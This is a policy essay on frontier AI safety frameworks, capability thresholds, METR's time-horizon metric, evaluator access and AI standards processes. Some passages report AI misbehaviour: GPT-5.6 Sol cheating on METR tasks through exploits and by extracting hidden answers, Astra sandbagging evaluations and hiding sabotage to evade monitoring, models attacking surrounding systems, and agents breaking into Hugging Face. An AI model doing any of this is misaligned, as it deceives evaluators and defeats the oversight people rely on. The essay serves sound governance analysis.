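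The other three companies describe actual danger, but in words rather than numbers. A company could argue either way about whether the factor of about 1.4 from the laboratory trial counts as "meaningful" or "significant" help. Google DeepMind's phrase about expected harm comes closest to a risk threshold, but it doesn't specify how much harm would be tolerated.

Anthropic and OpenAI tie some of their baselines to a past year, which keeps those baselines from rising with each new model. OpenAI compares biological assistance with what a novice could do with the tools of 2021. Anthropic, when it defines novel weapons, suggests using as the baseline a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. However, both companies can still take their rivals into account when they decide on safeguards.

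The choice of which risks to cover can matter more than the wording of the thresholds. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. A model with exceptional hacking skills might reach OpenAI's highest level without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic has other rules on misuse and could still restrict the model, but this policy wouldn't specify when to do so.

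### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level. It announced the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule this out. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

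OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. It made sense to act before it was certain, given the harm that missing a real danger could cause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI's rule for Critical models was stricter than this. It required a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not written that standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, though Astra may already have reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

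OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It slowed down partly because of Astra and partly because, in July, another set of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls.

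Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

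Whether this amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. A company that wanted to avoid that conclusion could have argued that one browser and one operating system were too few.

In the same announcement, OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It therefore never publicly rated a model as Critical and its safeguards as inadequate at the same time, which was the situation the halt rule existed for. The framework may have worked as intended, with OpenAI strengthening the safeguards as soon as it saw a warning. But a company that decides when to make its own finding can also delay it until it is ready to release the model. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI's staff first had enough evidence to rate Astra as Critical.

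Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of its safeguards and of its behaviour without them, but here too OpenAI did not say what results would have been unacceptable. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models, without their production safeguards, would attack surrounding systems instead of doing a difficult assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, had already criticised the framework for being unclear about what level of assurance against misuse would suffice.

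OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Most users got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers got access to its strongest cyber functions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions, but monitoring was one of the protections that had justified the release. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result, but readers cannot tell how bad it would have had to be to stop the launch.

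Later that month, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. Anthropic's policy requires models at CB-1 to have its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on dangerous requests and stronger security against theft. The policy doesn't require a delay if those protections are in place.

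A finding of CB-2 wouldn't have required a halt either, so less depended on this verdict than on OpenAI's. But this verdict may have been harder to reach. A model is at CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, from designing a new weapon to using it. Testers can't run that experiment. Anthropic had also revised the definition in May 2026 to more closely fit the threat it was worried about.

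### The pause pledge

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, contained a stronger promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The pledge left some room for judgement, since version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company use interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level if it couldn't apply the required protections immediately. But the pledge didn't depend on what competitors were doing.

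Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional pledge. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, it says, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises only the first unilaterally. It also found lists of required protections for future models too rigid.

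Two commitments to delay remain, both for models that cross the AI research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay as needed until its own precautions match theirs.

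This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is the case Anthropic was worried about, and the one in which the old pledge would have hurt it most. Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" a pause in that case, but the policy does not require one.

Every company can use Anthropic's argument. If each refuses to stop unless the others do, each refusal gives the others a reason to refuse, and no company makes a commitment its rivals can rely on. An unconditional pledge might at least show that stopping is possible. I don't think this fully answers Anthropic, because one company stopping could achieve nothing if its rivals ignored it. But the argument for continuing to race depends on Anthropic being safer than the company that would replace it, which Anthropic is hardly in a neutral position to judge.

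thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a broader criticism of this strategy. Anthropic hopes to pull other companies towards better safety practices by competing at the frontier, but competing there also encourages them to build more powerful systems faster. That is a poor trade if, as he believes, even Anthropic's own safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must acknowledge this publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if comparisons with rivals play a major role in the decision to go ahead.

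After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still slowed down, but voluntarily and for a period it chose itself. In November 2026 it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on security and safety, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei called the delay proactive, not a response to an incident, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

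Anthropic's changes to its AI research threshold are less noticeable than the lost pledge but may matter as much. It redefined the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. A model now crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In July Anthropic specified that the doubling condition is not met if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. But both remaining commitments to delay and the compulsory outside review depend on this threshold, so changing its definition can postpone all three.

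### Knowledge, speed and self-interest

The best argument for letting companies write thresholds is that they know their models. OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score was misleading and quickly built a better test. To do the same, an outside body would have needed access to the model, some knowledge of its training data, and experts in browser security. Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI tightened its controls within a day of its first finding on Astra, and Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years. GovAI also credits the companies' early frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

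Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that good practices spread through competition. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies soon take more interest in those practices. This could work well for practices that recruits notice and admire, but seems less likely to work for the exact wording of a threshold.

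The company that judges the risk also pays for the precautions. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitored, not counting delays. When a result is ambiguous, even a sincere company may find the interpretation that would cost it less more convincing.

Anthropic's review of its first year under its own safety standards shows that a company can break its rules and then decide that they were too strict. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late, left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests, and failed to design one set of tests to show the required safety margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin. Its reasons were sensible, since rushed tests can be worse tests and nobody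 could calculate the margin reliably.

Self-grading can be informative when the goal is specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. An outsider can at least see the original target and ask for the comparison, which is harder to do when the goal is to make a "strong argument".

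BusinessToday reports that Amodei himself now thinks voluntary commitments are insufficient and wants regulators to be able to stop a model's training or release. Companies' knowledge is a good reason to have them design tests and report the results quickly, but a much weaker reason to let them choose when a finding becomes official or loosen a threshold's definition while one of their own models is approaching it. A company could give up the power to loosen definitions for such a model without losing any expertise, by applying looser definitions only to models it has not begun to train.

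## How evaluation methods become shared practice

Companies choose their own tests, but some of the most influential ones come from small groups outside the companies. A test can start in a research paper, move into reports on new models, and then influence government institutes, official guidance and eventually the law. By then, a choice that a few researchers made because they had to choose something can look like an established method.

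The time horizon, which the Berkeley non-profit METR introduced in March 2025, is a good example. It describes a model's ability by how long a person would take to do the tasks the model can complete. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say METR's chart of rising time horizons helped prompt calls for slower AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

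### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, nearly all involving software, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and the researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For the 21 tasks without human timings, they used their own estimates.

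Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, and software scores the attempts, which the researchers convert into successes and failures. They fit a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, whatever the value of *β*.

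For a model with a time horizon of one hour and a *β* of 0.86, the formula predicts that it will complete 80% of tasks that take a person 12 minutes, 50% of one-hour tasks, and about 23% of four-hour tasks. This slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%.

The choice of 50% is therefore a convention with large effects. An employer who needs reliable work might care more about the 12-minute figure. A security official might worry about the four-hour tasks, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may only need to succeed once. METR had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates, such as 95%.

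Time horizons also depend on whom METR times. In a small experiment on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who normally maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so a time horizon of ten hours is best read as ten hours of work for a skilled newcomer.

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, don't dispute the exponential growth, but they question whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. They reanalysed METR's later data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 models. METR had no valid measurement of how long people took on 29% of those tasks, so it used experts' estimates. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes,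 whereas difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

This is mainly a problem for interpreting the past trend, since the leading models are no longer in that range. But it would have mattered to a regulator in 2024 who treated every tenfold increase as equally alarming.

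### What counts as success

In June 2026, METR ran its tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a method that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

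METR normally counts cheating as failure. METR (2026) also published what happened when it used other rules:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts a ten-hour task eight times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR drops those attempts, and 75% if cheating counts as success. The same eight attempts could therefore put the model's time horizon below, at or above ten hours. Dropping attempts also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, which helps explain why that model's interval extends to more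 than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if testers want to know whether a model can do honest engineering, though a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly. If they want to know what the model can achieve by any means, it makes more sense to count cheating as success, although a real project may have no hidden answer to steal. And if the worry is hacking, stealing the answer may be the skill testers should look for.

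If a safety framework required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold under METR's usual scoring rule and well above it under either alternative. Anyone who sets a threshold in terms of time horizons therefore has to specify the scoring rule too.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was a reasonable use of the remaining evidence, but those benchmark scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing.

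OpenAI also had a right to review METR's report before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

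Other evaluators face similar choices. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test changes their measured ability and how fast frontier AI appears to be improving. A common rule on cheating or computing power would make results easier to compare, but it could spread one group's mistake to every evaluator that adopts it.

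### From METR's paper to official guidance

METR soon made the time horizon part of its assessments of new models. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous, and it considered the new model to be such an improvement. The result was on trend, which supported that view.

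However, being on trend is reassuring only for a while. If horizons double every seven months, a model released 21 months from now could be on trend with a horizon eight times as long as today's.

UK AISI has its own version of the measure for hacking. It found that the length of the tasks models can complete without help in its cyber tests was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. The idea has spread without the test, since AISI uses its own tasks, so its figures and METR's can differ without either being wrong.

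The next stage is written guidance. The government institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Britain became its coordinator that same month, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network published its first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul.

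NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is mainly for outside evaluators who run tests that others wrote and software can grade. It doesn't cover tests of AI agents, which include METR's time horizon. For those tests, the governments' guidance refers readers to several other documents, including METR's own example protocol.

The guidance also recommends looking for existing tests in software packages such as Inspect, which UK AISI made freely available in 2024. Such packages may spread methods faster than any written advice, because a new evaluator with little money can install a ready-made test and is likely to accept many of its designers' choices.

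METR's measure doesn't seem to have reached the final stage, in which a law names a particular test. NAAIMES notes that an appendix to the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must be sound on its own terms, its results must hold outside the test, and others must be able to repeat it. These requirements are general, so companies and regulators will probably look to guidance like the network's to apply them. Evaluators' methods could therefore gain legal weight without legislators having considered them.

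METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies and refers to the EU code and California's law. A company revising its policy can use the comparison to see what its competitors do and what regulators have started to expect.

Industry bodies produce their own shared methods. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum began a series of reports on putting safety frameworks into practice. The first, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), draws on the experience of companies that adopted frameworks early. It acknowledges that developers assess their models differently, partly because they have different resources and expect different capabilities from them. A guide like this is useful because the people who run the tests know what goes wrong. But it can also define good practice as what companies already do.

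MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics best known for tests of computing speed, has taken a more standardised approach. Its AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots on how often they give unsafe answers, so that different products can be compared. It is closer to a product rating than to METR's attempts to measure how much an AI agent can do.

### Who drafts the guidance and who comments

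The network's guidance builds mostly on a draft by CAISI, part of the American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), was published on 30 January 2026. CAISI staff drew on research and their experience evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations.

Much of the draft is sensible advice on measurement. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that CAISI wants evaluators to write down what they are trying to measure, publish the uncertainty in their results, and avoid claims that go beyond what the test covered. CAISI also warns that giving a model internet access is an important decision because the model may look up the answers.

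NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was open for public comment until 31 March and asked readers in particular to point out missing practices, errors and terms that needed defining. CAISI did not plan to publish the responses, but it warned that they might be subject to public disclosure. Some respondents have published their own.

One response came from 18 civil society groups led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, whose *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) praised CAISI's work on making evaluations more valid and reproducible. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, the coalition's two main requests were to make civil rights principles explicit requirements and to add more tests designed for particular areas, such as housing and lending.

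Another response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), offered findings from the researchers' own work on the reliability of AI agents. CAISI could use these findings without changing the draft's purpose. The coalition's request was harder to accommodate because it concerned which harms evaluators should look for, while CAISI had asked mainly about how to test well.

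NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version or explained what it did with the comments, but the draft was already influencing other governments. CAISI hosted the network's members and industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025. In February, NIST (2026) announced that the preliminary consensus from these talks reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft, and that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the network. In July, the network was still citing the January draft.

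People who commented in March were therefore responding to a text that had already helped shape an international consensus. This might not matter much for advice about confidence intervals, but it would matter more if the network recommended thresholds. So far it has not, and its guidance doesn't even cover how to interpret results.

The network acknowledges that methods can influence what evaluators choose to measure. It warns that choosing to grade tests automatically can push people towards things that machines can easily score and away from what they wanted to know. It also says that evaluators should always mark different models' answers by the same criteria, but may need to prompt the models differently, since a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about what another can do.

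UK AISI published a post called *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026. The post describes the practices AISI thinks AI developers most urgently need, and how it plans to develop them with industry and others. Companies might therefore help shape these practices from the start, whereas NIST asked the public to comment on a finished draft. Early involvement could make the advice more workable, but it also gives companies a chance to rule out expensive options before anyone else has seen them.

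Four days later, NIST, the NSA and the US cyber defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control during training or testing. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI wrote them with its counterparts at the NSA and CISA, and that a task group from NIST's AI consortium gave feedback. Without public records of the consortium's meetings, outsiders may struggle to learn what the group asked for.

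### How well the network fits Haas's definition

The people in these organisations often work together. A 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes covered joint tests, shared research and staff transfers. Together, the two institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year and assessed the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026.

They also move between employers, as Jade Leung and Paul Christiano have done. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Daniel Ziegler worked on METR's time-horizon paper while at METR, but the paper lists him as an employee of Anthropic, whose models METR tests. These moves spread knowledge that is hard to learn from published papers, such as how to get the best performance out of a model. They may also make people reluctant to criticise a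 possible future employer, though nobody has shown that this affected METR's results.

Links like these amount to an epistemic community in Haas's sense only if the members also share values, beliefs about causes, tests of validity and a policy aim.

The groups come closest to agreement on tests of validity. CAISI, the network and the drafters of the EU code all want results that hold outside the test. The dispute over time horizons also suggests common ground. Nguyen and Fithian reached a different answer from METR's researchers, but they used METR's public data and judged their model by how well it predicted results not used to fit it, much as METR's researchers had done.

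There is less agreement on causes. METR thinks limited capability is currently a more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control than models' good behaviour. People who test frontier models may widely agree, but Nguyen and Fithian say opinions among AI researchers diverge wildly. Some expect AI to transform the world within a few years, while others expect it to spread slowly, like most technologies.

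The institutes have least in common in their values and policy aims. They work for governments with different interests, and CAISI has promised to advocate for American ones. The network has dropped "safety" from its name and now presents its work as the science of measurement, which it hopes will help people to trust and adopt AI. People can support that work whether they think evaluations should slow AI development or speed up the sale of AI to businesses.

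The whole network is therefore better described as a group of professionals with shared methods. It might contain a smaller epistemic community of people who see catastrophic risk as the main reason for testing and who work at METR, the institutes and the companies, but researchers would have to ask them what they believe to find out.

Shared methods give the network less influence than the ozone scientists Haas studied had. Evaluators can often agree on how to run a test while their governments disagree about why they want the result.

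### Testing depends on access

Evaluators need access to models, however good their methods are, and they can easily lose it. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting UK AISI test it beforehand. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

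Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro by publication. A senior US official defended the policy to Politico by saying "they're American companies". AISI had, however, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

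On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as a resumption of testing. But The Indian Express notes that the announcement did not name all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. It is therefore unclear what access AISI lost or regained. Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

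AISI gets its early access through voluntary agreements with companies. The September reports suggest that a company's consent may not be enough if its government objects, and a British law requiring access might not help much if an American order forbade it.

Without early access, AISI could still test a model once it was on sale, but that would be too late to influence the release, and the testers would usually face the model's ordinary safeguards. AISI could also test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In its cyber tests, two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that had to rely on open models would therefore learn about a dangerous hacking ability several months after the leading companies had built it.

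Dependence on access can also affect an evaluator's behaviour while it has access. METR needed OpenAI to provide a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning. An evaluator that expects to ask for the same things again has a reason to avoid needless conflict with the developer. METR still published the cheating and its own lack of independence, which is some evidence that it didn't stay quiet to protect its access.

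### Scientific advice without government approval

Governments also get advice from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broader review of the evidence on advanced AI's capabilities and risks, chaired by Bengio. UK AISI coordinated the interim version in 2024. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of a panel that advises Bengio, but the panel gave "technical feedback only", and neither it nor the report endorses any particular policy.

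People sometimes compare this report with those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the procedures differ. IPCC scientists write the assessment, and government delegates then approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists attend and can resist changes that would contradict the research.

Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later, because its own delegates accepted them. The AI report lacks this advantage because governments do not have to approve its wording. But they also cannot delay it or weaken a sentence in exchange for their consent, so Bengio and his colleagues can report an unwelcome finding more quickly and plainly.

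An IPCC assessment cycle lasts roughly six years. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, they would double about ten times in that period and become around a thousand times as long. However, most of the cycle is research and writing, and the approval session usually takes a week or two, so governments could in principle approve a short summary of the AI evidence every year. They would have to agree on how to describe results like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a delegation that preferred the 11-hour figure to the 270-hour one would have a respectable scientific argument for leaving out the larger number.

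## How formal standards bodies make a standard

Guidance from evaluators and government institutes gains influence when others choose to copy it, but a formal standard must first pass several votes. Most international standards on AI come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a committee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

The members of SC 42 are countries, each represented by its national standards body, such as ANSI for the United States. Participating members must vote and contribute to meetings, while observing members may attend and comment. ISO listed 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020. These figures had risen to 45 and 25 by the time of Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with standards experts.

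### From proposal to publication

A single set of rules for both organisations took effect on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had announced in May. The rulebook from ISO/IEC (2026) takes a standard through five main stages before publication:

| Stage | What happens | Time for votes or comments | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of votes cast, and experts from at least five countries |
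| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text | None fixed | Consensus in the group |
| Committee draft | All committee members can comment | 8 to 16 weeks a round | Consensus, in the chair's judgement |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies can vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies can vote | 6 weeks | Same as for the enquiry draft |

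A company can't propose a standard. OpenAI would have to persuade a national body to propose one, and UK AISI would have to go through Britain's. Outside organisations with the highest kind of liaison status can also make proposals and comment on drafts, but they can't vote. ISO lists MLCommons, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among them, but not the Frontier Model Forum.

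Abstentions don't count, so a minority of members can start a project. If 15 of the 45 participating members abstained, 20 votes in favor from the other 30 would be enough, and only five of those 20 members would have to nominate experts.

The experts write the text that everyone else responds to, so the convenors who run their working groups have some influence. Of the 13 convenors that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed in November 2024, 11 came from rich countries, one from China and one from South Africa. From the committee draft onwards, countries respond through national "mirror committees", such as LITD 30 at India's standards body, BIS.

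The committee must respond to every comment, but it doesn't have to satisfy everyone. Consensus means general agreement, without sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide which interests are important enough. Even sustained opposition can't block a standard by itself, though opponents can appeal.

To be approved, a draft needs the support of at least three-quarters of all the countries whose votes count, as well as two-thirds of the participating members that vote. Suppose participating members vote 24 to 12 in favour, which is exactly two-thirds. If nobody else votes, the draft fails because a third of all votes are against it. It can still pass if other countries cast at least 12 votes in favour, plus three more for each vote they cast against.

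A country that votes against a draft must also give technical reasons, or its vote doesn't count. This could be a problem for a country that objects to a threshold only because it allows too many deaths. If the committee's leaders doubted that this was a technical reason and couldn't settle the matter with the country, the dispute would go to a management board.

A draft that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise, countries vote on a final draft, whose technical content can't be changed. Any comments made at that stage are held until the next review.

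The default periods in the table add up to 38 weeks with one round of comments, and most of the rest of a project's time goes on drafting and answering comments. ISO and IEC now cancel any project that doesn't reach the final stage within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to a year. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, would have come close to that limit. SC 42 approved the project plan in October 2020 and the standard appeared in December 2023, which is longer than Anthropic took to revise its safety policy eight times.

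### The European committee and its deadlines

CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, have a joint AI committee called JTC 21. SC 42 depends on its members and partners to propose work, but JTC 21 is mostly carrying out a 2023 request from the European Commission. Its standards will also have more legal force, because companies can use them to show that they comply with the AI Act.

ISO gives each country one equal vote, whereas CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more weight in formal votes on a standard. CEN-CENELEC has 34 national members (Euronews, 2025). If all 34 voted and the nine smallest opposed a draft, their 26% of the votes could block it under ISO's rule, but the larger countries could outvote them under the European system.

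The standards were due in August 2025, but by April of that year CEN-CENELEC expected to finish them in 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who has edited several international AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that existing international standards don't cover.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that the measures also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several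 committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

The warning seems reasonable. The experts who are already active are likely to be those whose employers can spare them, so speeding up the work in this way may also narrow the range of people who write the text. But a late standard causes problems too, since companies have to prepare for legal duties without knowing what will satisfy them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after each standard is published, the Commission will check whether it accurately reflects the law.

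These standards mainly cover AI systems in uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk. A separate Code of Practice covers general-purpose models, so even if JTC 21 had finished its standards on time, they would probably not have set a threshold for a frontier model.

### What 42001 and 23894 require

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess and treat risks, consider the effects on people and society, audit itself and keep improving. Independent auditors can certify that it meets these requirements. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as a company that uses the standard, although their interviewees said few organisations have adopted international AI standards.

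ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on managing AI risk. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an organisation that sets its own risk criteria under this guidance should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, determine the level of risk, keep its measurements consistent, and deal with several risks that occur together or in sequence. It should also review public information about comparable systems. Top management is ultimately responsible.

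Neither standard sets a limit on acceptable risk. In the invented example of an attack that a model makes easier, one company might tolerate 10 extra expected deaths a year and another 100. Both could follow 23894 carefully and get certified under 42001, as long as they defined their criteria, applied them consistently, kept records and made senior managers responsible. A certificate is therefore some evidence that a company is well organised, but little evidence of whether its models are safe enough to release.

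Standards committees have good reasons for leaving the level open. The same standard has to suit a hospital's scheduling software and a chatbot, which can do very different amounts of harm. Countries also disagree about values. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination, which compares how often employers select people from different groups, would be illegal to apply in the UK. A committee that needs broad agreement can avoid such disputes by standardising the procedure and leaving the numbers out.

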